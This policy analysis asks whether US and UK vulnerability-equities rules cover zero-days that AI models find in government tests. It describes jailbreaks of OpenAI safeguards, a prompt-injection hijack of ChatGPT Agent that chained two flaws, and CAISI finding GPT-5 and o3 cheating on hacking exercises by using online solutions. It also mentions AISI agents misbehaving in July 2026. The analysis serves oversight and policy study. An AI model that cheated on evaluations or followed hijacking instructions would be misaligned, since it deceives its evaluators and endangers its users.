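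The estimates used in the comparison are uncertain too. Moussouris told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for this kind of risk and even Microsoft struggles to gauge it. A company may know how many of its direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or banking machines. The volunteers who maintain a free web server would probably know even less, since anyone can copy it without telling them.

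### The default is disclosure

The charter presumes that flaws should be disclosed, rather than assigning weights to the factors. Its stated purpose is to protect the public by disclosing flaws "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. It also describes disclosure as clearly in the national interest in "the vast majority of cases".

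If board members take those words seriously, the CIA carries the burden of proof. "Demonstrable" means it must offer evidence, not just a hunch that the flaw may be useful. "Overriding" means the interest must outweigh the danger to everyone else who runs the server. General curiosity about a foreign ministry would fail this test, but evidence that the ministry was helping to plan an attack might pass if there was also good reason to think the CIA had no other way to get access.

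A White House statement that accompanied the charter described a need to preserve "some select capability" against extremely capable adversaries who might otherwise go unnoticed. That suggests the exception was intended for a small number of flaws, to be used against unusually difficult targets. However, the charter does not define "overriding" and leaves the board to judge whether its own decisions meet the standard.

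This presumption also depends on who is in office. Healey told Zero Day that the process was one of the few places where a president could "set the dial" between defence and offence. Healey added that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. Congress has imposed reporting duties, but the VEP is otherwise executive policy, and no statute prevents such a change.

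### What Congress and the public learn

The charter requires the NSA, as secretariat, to write an annual report covering 1 October to 30 September. The NSA must classify the report at the lowest level it can and include an unclassified summary. The charter allows but does not require officials to give the report to Congress.

Congress created a firmer reporting duty in December 2019, in section 6720 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020 (50 U.S.C. § 3316a). Each year the Director of National Intelligence must send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report covering the previous year. The report must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted to the VEP, the number of those that the government disclosed to vendors or the public, and the number that agencies excluded from review, by category.

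An unclassified appendix must give the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. An amendment of March 2022 also requires the Director to publish the appendix. The public is therefore entitled to learn how many flaws the government disclosed, but not how many it considered, kept or left out.

The law also required a report within 90 days on how each intelligence agency decides what to submit and which official decides. An agency that significantly changes its method must tell the committees within 30 days. These requirements cover the NSA but not CAISI, which is not part of the intelligence community. They concern only the decision to submit, so they do not clearly cover changes to how the board votes or to the default.

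So far the law has produced one public count. ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosed flaws for fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were initial submissions and ten were reconsiderations of flaws from earlier years. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published the appendix as the Biden administration was ending. It cites the law as section "6270", apparently by swapping two digits.

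The ten reconsiderations show that the government sometimes discloses flaws it had kept, although ODNI did not explain why it disclosed these ones or how long it had held them. If officials had found other people exploiting the flaws, the number would be useful evidence of how often rediscovery happens, as Zero Day points out.

The 29 disclosures from initial submissions are hard to interpret without the total submitted. If the government still disclosed about 90 percent of new submissions, as it has claimed to do in the past, it received about 32 and retained about three. If it disclosed only half, it retained 29. Both possibilities fit the published page.

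ODNI did not supply the second figure that the law requires, the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched, because it said the intelligence community does not collect this information. That is odd, since the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up with the vendor. Individual agencies may be following up without anyone adding up the results, or they may not be following up at all. The difference is important for the web server, because its users stay exposed if the volunteers never act on a report.

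Zero Day reported that ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018, but had released only the one for 2023. No appendix for a later year appears to be public. The committees see more, but an aide to Wyden told the newsletter that even the classified reports don't allow proper oversight. The aide added that the public cannot tell how many decisions are unanimous, how often the agencies that hack outvote the agencies that defend, or how many cases end in an appeal.

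### The charter in late 2026

The 2017 charter still appears to be in force. The government has published no replacement, and the text of the law that the Government Publishing Office certified in April 2026 still defines the VEP by the document of 15 November 2017 "or any successor document". In September 2026, Healey and Daniel called for changes to the process, which they treated as still operating. Some caution is warranted because the law's wording would also cover a classified replacement.

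The charter is partly out of date. It predates CISA, which Congress created in 2018, and the National Cyber Director, a White House post Congress added in 2021. Neither is named in the charter's list of board members, though CISA can take part through its parent department, Homeland Security. The White House also abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018, which left the directorship to whichever official counts as the "equivalent successor".

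The most likely candidate for VEP director is the National Security Council's senior director for cyber. Alexei Bulazel returned to the council in 2025 as Special Assistant to the President and Senior Director for Cyber, according to HSToday's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role*. This is an inference from his title, which closely matches the one in the charter, because the government does not seem to have named a VEP director publicly.

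Bulazel still held the post in September 2025, when Nextgov's *US can focus on both offensive and defensive cyber, top NSC official says* (2025) covered a conference speech. Bulazel expected the United States to do more offensive hacking and called it a tool "that we'll be unafraid to use", while insisting that ordinary defence still mattered. An official with those views could apply the charter's default faithfully, but would probably have some sympathy for the CIA's case for keeping the web server flaw.

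## Whether US testing bodies must submit what they find

On the most natural reading of the 2017 charter, CAISI may skip the equities process if it plans to quickly tell the web server's volunteers about the missing check. Otherwise, it must submit the flaw. The same rule covers the NSA. No official appears to have ruled on the question in public, and one annex of the charter is secret, so the reading needs checking clause by clause.

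The argument for a duty to submit is that CAISI and the NSA are parts of the US government, so when one of their tests finds a zero-day, the government has learned of a flaw. On this argument, the flaw meets the charter's threshold because it is new and not public, and no exception applies, so the agency must submit it. Every step is open to dispute, but by far the strongest objections are to the claim that no exception applies.

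### Who the charter covers

The charter's scope clause covers all components and personnel of the government, whether civilian, military or contractor. That includes both CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

The drafters could have meant to include a body like CAISI, even though it did not exist in 2017 and has no use for a secret flaw, because the process exists to weigh the interests of the whole government. The CIA may want to use a flaw that CAISI finds to read a foreign ministry's files, but it can't ask for a flaw it has never heard of. The scope clause is enough to include CAISI without relying on Commerce's seat on the ERB, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the drafters may have wanted Commerce there only to speak for American companies.

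Another objection is that a private company's AI model found the flaw. The opening paragraph of the U.S. government's charter covers this fairly well, because it concerns flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", by whatever means. A later sentence refers more narrowly to flaws the government discovered. Even so, people have long found flaws with automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of malformed input until it crashes, and nobody credits the discovery to the fuzzer instead of the agency running it.

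The February 2010 policy, released in redacted form in 2015 as the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, supports the same reading. It applied to flaws "from whatever source", including those reported by companies or foreign allies. If one agency asked another for an evaluation and the evaluators found a flaw, they could tell the requesting agency at the same time as they submitted the flaw to the process, so the flaw still went to review. The 2017 charter replaced this policy, and the clause was presumably written for evaluations of products, not AI models, so it is only a hint about how officials would see the matter now.

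Passing a flaw informally to another agency would not avoid the duty to submit it either. If a CAISI tester emailed the exploit to a friend at the NSA and submitted nothing, the NSA would then know of the flaw and have the same duty to submit it that CAISI had.

### New, unknown and exploitable

To enter the process, a flaw must be both "newly discovered" and "not publicly known", as the charter defines those terms. A flaw is newly discovered if the government found it after 16 February 2010, the date of the original policy, so a zero-day that CAISI has held for two years still counts as new. A flaw is publicly known if the vendor is aware of it or if information about it is in the public domain. This definition is broader than the 2010 one.

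The definitions exclude most benchmark flaws, such as the V8 flaws in the Kimi K3 test, because they were public before the tests. Some of the attack code that the models wrote was probably new, but a new exploit for a public flaw does not make the flaw count as unknown.

The charter's definition of a zero-day includes exploitability. An objector can therefore fairly say that the results of traditional bug-hunting may not qualify, since a tool may report hundreds of crashes and nobody knows which of them an attacker could use. The objection is weaker for tests of hacking ability, because testers often score a model on whether its exploit works. The model that found the missing check in the web server returned a working exploit, so CAISI has little reason to doubt that the flaw is exploitable.

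The agency holding the flaw decides whether it meets the threshold. The 2010 policy expressly gave agencies this job, and Congress assumed the same arrangement when it added reporting duties to the U.S. Code. An agency that wanted to avoid review could define "exploitable" narrowly, and the other members of the board would have no chance to disagree.

### Flaws that the finder plans to disclose quickly

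The charter includes one large, deliberate exemption. Flaws found through security research or incident response that are "intended to be disclosed in a rapid fashion" do not go through adjudication. This makes sense, since the charter already presumes disclosure and a week of consultation would only delay the patch. If CAISI's model finds the missing check on Monday and CAISI tells the volunteers on Tuesday, Commerce has nothing to submit and the CIA has no chance to argue for keeping the flaw secret.

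CAISI seems to have worked this way at least once. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two previously unknown vulnerabilities that CAISI found in July 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the systems that the agent could reach in a session, and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. At that point in the ordinary VEP timetable, the NSA would have been notifying the other agencies that a flaw existed. OpenAI does not mention the VEP, and CAISI probably had no need to use it.

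The Defense Department has a precedent too. DARPA, its research agency, ran a two-year contest in which teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, and in the final round the seven finalists' systems found 54 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), all 18 were going to the projects' maintainers through responsible disclosure. The maintainers had already found and patched one of them in parallel, an example of rediscovery. DARPA's position was much like CAISI's, since it wanted to measure AI systems and ended up with zero-days in other people's software. But it ran the contest publicly and for the benefit of defenders, so there was never much doubt that it intended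 to disclose them. The NSA's benchmarking, by contrast, is classified.

The drafters may have meant the carve-out only for outside researchers who bring flaws to the Department of Homeland Security, whose staff also respond to hacking incidents. On that narrower reading, CAISI would have to submit the web server flaw even if it wanted to tell the volunteers tomorrow, and reporting the ChatGPT Agent flaws directly would have broken the rules unless officials submitted them at the same time. The broad reading seems better because the drafters did not limit the carve-out to outsiders, and their evident reason for it, avoiding pointless delay, applies equally to government researchers. Grading a model might not count as research into web servers, but a tester who examines the exploit to see whether it is real is doing security research in the ordinary sense.

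Much then depends on whose intention counts. At CAISI, the testers, their managers and the department are likely to agree. At the NSA, a tester may want to warn the volunteers about a flaw while a colleague wants to exploit it, and the agency has no single intention until someone senior decides. A careful official would submit the flaw at that point, because the board was created for this kind of disagreement.

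The charter does not define "rapid" either, but it sets a target of seven business days for telling the vendor once the board has decided to disclose, which is a sensible benchmark for a flaw that skips the board. If CAISI plans to wait six weeks for its evaluation report, it is hard to call the disclosure rapid. The carve-out can also stop applying if CAISI changes its plans. If it plans on Monday to tell the volunteers but agrees on Wednesday to hold off because the CIA has asked for time, Commerce has to submit the flaw.

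A tester who leaves a flaw in a folder of results has no plan to disclose it, so the carve-out does not apply. But nobody can check whether an agency plans to disclose, and one that sincerely intends to tell the vendor may still not have done so a year later. The 2010 policy was better in one respect. Agencies that used its research exemption still had to notify the secretariat, so someone outside the finder's office had a record. The public text of the 2017 charter does not clearly require such notice for the carve-out. The official statistics don't help, because the law requires a count only of flaws the government disclosed through the VEP, which leaves out any that CAISI reports directly to a vendor.

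### Nondisclosure terms and other exceptions

Partner agreements and sensitive operations can also keep a flaw out of review. The details are in Annex C, which is classified, but part of the outline is public. Zero Day reports that agencies do not have to submit flaws they buy under a nondisclosure agreement, which a seller may demand so that it can sell the same flaw to other customers. Flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. Agencies must still report excluded flaws to the chair of the ERB, and all the members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded.

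This could matter a great deal for AI testing, because the June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register attaches nondisclosure terms to early access. If an agreement treated everything the model produces during testing as confidential, the government would have promised a private company not to share the model's description of the missing check. An NSA lawyer could then argue that a partner agreement restricts what the government may disclose, and that the flaw should be treated like those the agency bought under a nondisclosure agreement.

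The comparison is not very good. A company that sells a zero-day needs the flaw to stay secret because the flaw is its product. An AI developer wants to protect its model, but it has no obvious interest in hiding a flaw in someone else's web server, and it would be embarrassed if hospitals stayed exposed because of its contract. The government can keep a model's design and test scores secret and still tell the volunteers that a message can overflow the space set aside for it.

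These interests could still conflict. If CAISI sent the volunteers twenty subtle flaws in a week, competitors might guess that a powerful new model was coming, and the developer might ask CAISI to wait until release. A wait of up to 30 days would not be rapid disclosure, so CAISI would have to submit the flaws or show that the agreement brought them within the partner exception. Whether the exception applied would depend on the wording of the agreement and of Annex C. Nondisclosure terms probably do not exempt a flaw from the process by default, but broadly drafted ones might. This conflict does not arise when the developer is also the vendor, as with ChatGPT Agent, because the government only needs to tell the company it promised confidentiality.

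Testing with allies raises a similar issue. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together, and they might one day jointly use a model to search current software for vulnerabilities. If AISI found a zero-day in its run and passed it to CAISI under a memorandum of understanding, the flaw might never enter the American process, and British rules would largely determine what happened to it.

The exception for sensitive operations looks less relevant to testing. The NSA's benchmarking is classified, but measuring a model is not an operation against anyone, and secrecy alone would be an odd reason to exempt a flaw from a process whose records are mostly secret. The exception would be more relevant if NSA staff used a borrowed model to search software for flaws because a target used that software. That would be preparation for a break-in, which the "use" requirements the order envisages might forbid. Without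 Annex C, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the exception covers.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the government set up under the same order, does not settle any of this. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that it leaves the testing scheme in Section 3 unchanged. A tester might choose to send a flaw there, but this would not obviously count as rapid disclosure, because the report would go to a government clearinghouse rather than the vendor.

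### What makes an agency submit

If CAISI does not submit a flaw that it should, it will probably face few consequences. The reporting law does not require anyone to submit flaws, and the public charter sets no penalty for failing to.

Zero Day reports that agencies did not follow the 2010 policy until 2013, and none appears to have faced consequences.

Congress has some oversight of the NSA through the yearly classified report. If the NSA started treating flaws found in AI tests as covered by partner agreements, the number of exclusions reported in that category should rise, and committee staff could ask why. The one-off report on how intelligence agencies decide what to submit is less useful because it was due in early 2020, when the government tested AI models for hacking ability far less than it does now.

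The reporting law does not cover CAISI, so pressure would have to come from inside Commerce, most plausibly from its ERB representative, who would look foolish if the department's own testers ignored the process. The volunteers would not know that CAISI had found the flaw, and they probably could not sue even if they did, because internal policies of this kind normally instruct officials without giving outsiders any rights.

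Neither CAISI nor the NSA appears to have published a rule for testers that would show what the agencies think their duty is. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that CAISI had identified security issues in the two companies' systems and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. It did not explain what CAISI would do with a flaw in a third party's software. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) describes federal agencies as continuing to emphasise coordinated disclosure, and mentions the NSA and CISA in that connection. This general support for disclosure does not settle whether an NSA tester who finds a zero-day should report it to the vendor or to the secretariat. The NSA may well have an internal rule that it has not published.

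### Borderline finds

Since the testers' own agency makes the first decision, a lot depends on how it handles flaws less clear-cut than the missing check.

Suppose the model makes the web server crash, but neither it nor the staff have used the crash to take control of the machine. If any stranger can cause the crash by sending a message, the flaw is already exploitable, because an attacker could knock a hospital's website offline. Congress's definition of a vulnerability, which closely follows the charter's, includes weaknesses that could affect the availability of information as well as its secrecy. If the crash happens only when the server's own administrator loads a damaged file, it may be a harmless bug. Deciding too early can be a mistake. CAISI first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other defences, and found a way past those defences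 only after more analysis. A duty to submit would arise once the staff learned that the flaw was exploitable. This gives a reluctant agency a reason not to look, though testers who have a capable model can ask it to try writing an exploit.

The question is easier for a flaw in software that the testers built for their own simulated network. The charter covers software that a government agency writes for itself, but here the testing body is the vendor. Once its staff notice the flaw, the vendor is aware of it, so the flaw counts as publicly known even though no member of the public knows about it, and the testing body does not have to submit it. The answer changes if the flaw is in a free component that the staff copied into their network, because the component's maintainers do not know about the flaw. It may also change if a contractor wrote the software and has sold it to other agencies.

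The charter covers government contractors. If CAISI hires a security company to run its tests and an employee of the company finds the missing check, the flaw falls under the charter just as it would if a civil servant had found it. The 2010 policy explicitly included outside organisations under contract to the government. A company that OpenAI pays to test a model is not a government contractor for that work and may report its finds as it likes. It is less clear whether the charter covers the finds of a security company that does the government's testing but insists on keeping control of what it finds. Its contract would begin to resemble the nondisclosure agreements that sellers of zero-days use, and the partner exception might apply.

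If a CAISI agent finds that a company has left a cloud storage folder open to anyone on the internet, the finding falls outside the VEP. The charter excludes poor configuration that gives up security for convenience or reliability, misuse of features that work as designed, and the discovery that a product has no security features. Excluding misconfiguration is sensible because one customer's careless setting is that customer's problem to fix and gives the government no information about other users. The exclusion is harder to defend if the cloud provider ships the dangerous setting as the default and thousands of customers have the same open folder. An official could then reasonably call it a flaw in the provider's product. The exclusion also means that the charter doesn't require CAISI to warn the company, though staying silent would be hard to justify.

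A model may find a flaw without anyone noticing. During a 15-hour run, for example, it might find and exploit a missing check while the staff record only that the run succeeded. The charter covers flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", and an agency does not, in the ordinary sense, know what is in a log that no one has read. The duty to submit the flaw therefore begins only when somebody reads the log, even if that is years later, and only if the flaw is still unknown to the vendor and the public.

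Testing bodies could find zero-days by reviewing transcripts of their tests. CAISI has described using this kind of review to look for cheating in agents' attempts at 40 hacking exercises. It found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved the task by using an online solution, and one in which o3 had. A testing body that arranged never to look at its transcripts would comply with the letter of the charter while holding working attacks that a thief could read. The model's developer might also read them if the model was running on the developer's computers.

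### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as explaining how to grow a pathogen. Government testers routinely look for jailbreaks. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI handled the results as more than a dozen vulnerability reports. It addressed some with engineering fixes, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training the classifiers that screen conversations. OpenAI's use of the word "vulnerability" does not bind the ERB, and the 2017 VEP charter was not written with chatbots in mind.

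The case for including jailbreaks starts from the definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that could be exploited or could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An AI service is an information system, and a jailbreak exploits a weakness in it. Supporters hold that the result of an attack matters more than its mechanism. If a command makes a system leak private records, the harm to victims is the same whether the system is a chatbot or a database.

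On the other side, many jailbreaks don't leak or alter anyone's information. The user only receives text that the developer wanted to withhold. That looks a lot like misuse of a feature, since the model is meant to produce text on request. A jailbreak is also an odd thing to report for patching. A model's rules come from its training data, so there may be no faulty code to correct, and the same input may work only some of the time. A board that meets monthly could not review every phrase that sometimes gets past a filter.

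The most workable approach is probably to judge each attack by the harm it does. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text would stay outside the process, however dangerous the text, and the testers would deal with the developer directly. An attack that hides instructions in a web page, so that an AI agent reading the page sends its user's files to a stranger, breaches confidentiality and would qualify if it was new and reliable enough to use. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent shows why officials should not dismiss this second kind of attack. CAISI found two conventional vulnerabilities that became usable only when combined with a hijack of the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. Anyone who ignored the hijack would have concluded that the two vulnerabilities were not exploitable and did not need review.

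Whether a flaw in a model is classified as a vulnerability will rarely matter for American developers, because the testers normally want the developer to fix the problem and will report it at once. It matters more for a company like Moonshot, whose models CAISI also tests. If CAISI learned how to make a Chinese model leak its users' documents, and a foreign ministry had started using that model, some officials would want to keep the method secret, and few would hurry to help Moonshot. The public charter does not exempt foreign vendors' products, but the board would hear of the method only if someone at Commerce thought a prompt could be a vulnerability.

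The conclusions below assume that the agency does not plan to tell the vendor about the flaw quickly. If it does, the rapid-disclosure exception applies and the flaw does not go to the board in any of these cases.

| What the test turns up | In, out or unclear | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| A crash that any outsider can cause remotely | In | Definition of a zero-day: already exploitable, as a way to knock the service offline |
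| A crash that nobody has shown to be exploitable | Unclear; in once someone shows that it is | Definition of a zero-day |
| A flaw in software that the agency built only for its test network | Out, unless the flaw is in an outside component | Definition of "publicly known": the vendor is aware |
| A zero-day that a government contractor finds | In, unless its contract triggers the partner exception | Scope, which includes contractors |
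| A misconfigured cloud account | Out; unclear if the setting is the provider's default | Exclusion of misconfigurations |
| A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text | Unclear, probably out | Exclusion of misused features |
| A hijack that makes an AI agent leak its user's data | Unclear, probably in | Definition of a vulnerability |
| A zero-day in a log that nobody has read | Out until someone notices it | Purpose clause: the government "obtains knowledge" |

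## The UK process and whether it covers the AI Security Institute

If the testers who found the missing check worked for AISI in London, they would have no clear published rule to follow. The American charter applies to the whole government, so the hard questions there are about its exceptions. It is uncertain whether the British process applies to AISI, which belongs to a civilian department, because GCHQ runs the process and describes it as the way the intelligence agencies handle flaws they find. The answer probably depends on whether anyone at GCHQ learns of the flaw.

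### How GCHQ decides

GCHQ published its account of the process a year and two weeks after the White House released the VEP charter, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes the three bodies involved in the process, which the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects.

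- The Equities Technical Panel consists of specialists from across the intelligence agencies. A year earlier, IPCO had reported that the Ministry of Defence also supplies experts.
- The GCHQ Equity Board has a senior civil servant as its chair, usually from the NCSC. Other departments attend "as required".
- The Equities Oversight Committee, under the chief executive of the NCSC, checks that the process is working and can take cases that the board passes up.

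The chief executive of the NCSC normally makes the final decision. GCHQ says decisions can also be escalated to its director and possibly to the Foreign Secretary, the minister responsible for the agency.

An official whose job is to defend British networks would therefore normally decide whether the web server's volunteers hear about the missing check. But that official works for the director of GCHQ, who also wants to break into foreign networks. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended this arrangement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, arguing that if the NCSC were separate, the other agencies would still look for flaws, and the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or influence what happened to them. That is a good argument for including defenders, but not for drawing nearly all the participants from intelligence agencies. The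 department responsible for England's hospitals would have a say on the web server flaw only if it were invited.

GCHQ groups the questions officials consider under three headings. Under "possible remediation", they ask whether the volunteers could patch the missing check and whether operators could protect themselves without a patch. Under "operational necessity", they ask what intelligence the flaw would bring and whether GCHQ could get it another way. Under "defensive risk", they ask who in Britain runs the server, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely somebody else is to find the flaw.

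GCHQ has not published weights for these questions, so a lot depends on its starting presumption of disclosure. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, GCHQ should retain a flaw only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit". Levy said in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* that GCHQ might also retain a flaw if disclosure could make the product's users less safe.

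According to a statement in Punchline Gloucester's *GCHQ doesn't always tell companies about vulnerable software*, the intelligence purpose must relate to a current case or one in the near future, and officials must keep it under review. GCHQ could therefore keep the web server flaw only if it were trying to read the foreign ministry's files now or expected to try soon, not just because the flaw might be useful one day. If GCHQ keeps the flaw, it must review the decision within twelve months.

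The published exceptions include flaws that a partner country has already put through a similar review and then shared with Britain. They also include flaws in products that the vendor no longer supports, on the reasoning that nobody would write a patch. That is usually right but not always. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of some Windows machines without a password. Microsoft thought it serious enough to patch Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it had stopped supporting. (BlueKeep also affected versions that Microsoft still supported, so the exception would not have applied to it.)

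BlueKeep is one of the few public clues to how the process works in practice. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, set out three possible explanations. GCHQ may have found the flaw and disclosed it straight away, used it until an adversary got hold of it, or caught an adversary using it. Weaver thought that all three would reflect well on the agency and urged it to reveal which was true, but it does not appear to have done so. The explanations imply different policies. The first would mean that GCHQ gave up a very powerful attack for the sake of defence, while the second would mean that it left Windows users exposed until an adversary obtained the flaw.

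### What the inspectors found

In November 2018, GCHQ invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects the use of surveillance powers, to oversee the process. The oversight had no statutory basis at that point, so it depended on GCHQ's cooperation.

On two visits in 2019, IPCO's inspectors saw evidence that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far it was assessing the aggregate risk of those decisions over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GCHQ holds ten flaws, and each has a 5 percent chance that a hostile group will rediscover it within a year. Each decision to retain a flaw may look reasonable. But if the chances are independent, the probability that the group finds at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A board that looks at one flaw at a time can therefore run a total risk that it would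 not have accepted.

The inspectors also wanted better ministerial oversight. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Foreign Secretary must have regard to the public interest in the security of telecommunication systems, which is hard to do without knowing how GCHQ's decisions affect that security. IPCO expected GCHQ to send the Foreign Secretary its first annual report on the process.

IPCO's inspectors were satisfied with the substance of GCHQ's decisions, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2020*, but an outsider could not get a coherent picture from the written record of how GCHQ had reached a particular decision. This weakens the favourable verdict a little, because the inspectors must have relied partly on what GCHQ staff told them. They also watched a meeting of the Equity Board and were impressed by its openness to challenge. By 2021 the records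 had improved enough for IPCO to review decisions after the event, according to its *Annual Report 2021*.

IPCO does not appear to have reported how GCHQ answered the question about aggregate risk. Its accounts of the process for 2019 to 2022 also do not include the number of flaws that GCHQ disclosed or retained. The assurance from an independent judge's office that the decisions were reasonable has some value, but readers cannot check it.

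The commissioner's oversight became statutory on 8 December 2022 under *The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022*. The commissioner must now keep the process under review, including by audit, inspection and investigation, so GCHQ can no longer end the oversight by withdrawing its invitation. The regulations do not let the commissioner overrule a decision. They also do not require GCHQ to keep its presumption in favour of disclosure or to list its exceptions.

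The inspectors have commented less on the process in public since then. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among the duties that the commissioner has taken on without extra money, but not among the year's eight key issues. IPCO now concentrates on the matters it considers most significant, so the omission may mean that inspectors found nothing alarming. IPCO also expected its budget to fall by about 4 percent in 2025/26, to £15.31 million, and warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

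### Whether AISI's finds go in

The simplest view is that AISI is outside the process. When GCHQ announced the process in 2018, it described it as the way "the UK intelligence community" handles "the vulnerabilities we discover". IPCO defines an equity as a vulnerability known to GCHQ, and the 2022 regulations refer to a process "operated by GCHQ". AISI is a separate body, and GCHQ does not know about a flaw that appears only in AISI's test results. On this view, AISI could tell the software's maintainers about a flaw immediately without asking anyone. It could also leave the flaw unreported for a year, and the commissioner would have no authority to inspect its records.

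The strongest evidence against this view comes from IPCO's inspectors. After a visit in January 2022, they noted in the *Annual Report 2022* that GCHQ runs the process "on behalf of the whole of Government". They asked GCHQ to clarify how it ensures the process considers flaws that other public authorities discover or acquire, and promised to report on progress the following year. The 2019 report also mentioned that analysts at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government" might identify vulnerabilities. If the process serves the whole government, the web server flaw arguably belongs in it as soon as AISI's testers understand what they have found.

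In both reports, however, IPCO was discussing operational work, and grading a model is not operational work. It probably had in mind bodies that break into devices as part of their job, such as the National Crime Agency, which in 2020 applied for a warrant for an operation to penetrate EncroChat, an encrypted communications platform. AISI did not yet exist in January 2022.

The inspectors' question also suggests they had not seen a reliable way for GCHQ to learn about flaws that other bodies find. GCHQ may be expected to consider flaws from across the government even though no published rule requires other bodies to report them. The 2022 regulations did not fill that gap. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* (2022), a minister told the House of Lords that the regulations formalised the commissioner's existing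 functions and did not expand the remit.

The gap could matter even if AISI itself has no use for the flaw. Suppose AISI passes the exploit to the National Crime Agency, which wants to hack a drug trafficker who uses the same web server software. The agency would need a warrant, and a judge would consider whether the hacking was necessary and proportionate. Whether several million other websites should stay exposed is a separate question, and GCHQ might never get to consider it.

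The most plausible reading is that the flaw enters the process when AISI tells the NCSC about it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so a flaw it knows about is "known to GCHQ" in the ordinary sense of the words, whoever found it. AISI would have good reason to tell the NCSC, which has far more experience of reporting flaws to vendors. In the first quarter of 2018, Microsoft named the NCSC among the top five finders of flaws in its products.

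If AISI tells the volunteers first, the flaw stops being a zero-day and GCHQ has nothing left to decide. If AISI asks the NCSC for help first, GCHQ can consider whether to keep the flaw. The presumption in favour of disclosure makes it likely that the volunteers would still hear about it, perhaps after a delay. But if GCHQ decided to keep it, an AISI official who told the volunteers anyway might be revealing intelligence information, which can be a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989. GCHQ may have an understanding with AISI that it will pass such reports on, but neither has published one.

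Levy argued for keeping the NCSC inside GCHQ, expecting a separate NCSC to see fewer of the flaws the intelligence agencies find. AISI is separate from those agencies, so they may see fewer of the flaws it finds. That is good for the volunteers if AISI reports flaws promptly, but less good if AISI's testers cannot tell how dangerous a flaw is and never ask the people who could.

A flaw might also enter the process because intelligence staff took part in the test, depending on what they did. The NCSC reviewed the design of AISI's Zero Energy network, but that review would not have shown which flaws a model would later find in it. NCSC specialists also worked alongside the teams in the government's AI hackathons. If one of those teams had found a zero-day in a commercial product, someone from GCHQ would probably have known the same day.

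The hardest case is one where a GCHQ analyst on loan to AISI reads a test log and recognises a flaw. GCHQ could say that it knows about the flaw because its employee does. AISI could reply that the analyst was working for AISI at the time and owes it confidentiality. GCHQ has not published a rule on this. It would be sensible to settle this in the terms of the loan, before the analyst reads any logs, because afterwards each side will have a preferred answer.

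### What AISI has published

AISI does not appear to have published a policy on software zero-days it finds in testing. Its closest publication, *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the NCSC, considers how far vulnerability disclosure methods can help with bypasses of an AI model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies saw promise in programmes that pay outsiders to report such bypasses, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic had launched.

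This shows that AISI favours reporting problems to the people who can fix them and works out its views on disclosure with a part of GCHQ, but it does not settle what happens to the web server flaw. A developer wants to know how someone got past its model's filters, and GCHQ would rarely have a reason to object to AISI telling the developer. The web server's missing check could be very useful to GCHQ, and the volunteers who need to hear about it were not involved in the test.

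AISI told GitHub and others affected after its agents misbehaved in July 2026, which is better evidence. But nobody had an intelligence reason to keep them quiet, so the incidents don't show what AISI would do if GCHQ asked it to wait.

The NCSC's plans make the boundary harder to draw. It already works with outside researchers who look for flaws, and The Stack's *NCSC looks to tap fresh blood for vulnerability research initiative* reports that it wants to involve experts in applying AI to that work. AISI has such experts. If they ran a model on real products for the NCSC, the aim would be to find flaws rather than to grade the model, and it would be hard to argue that the results fell outside GCHQ's process.

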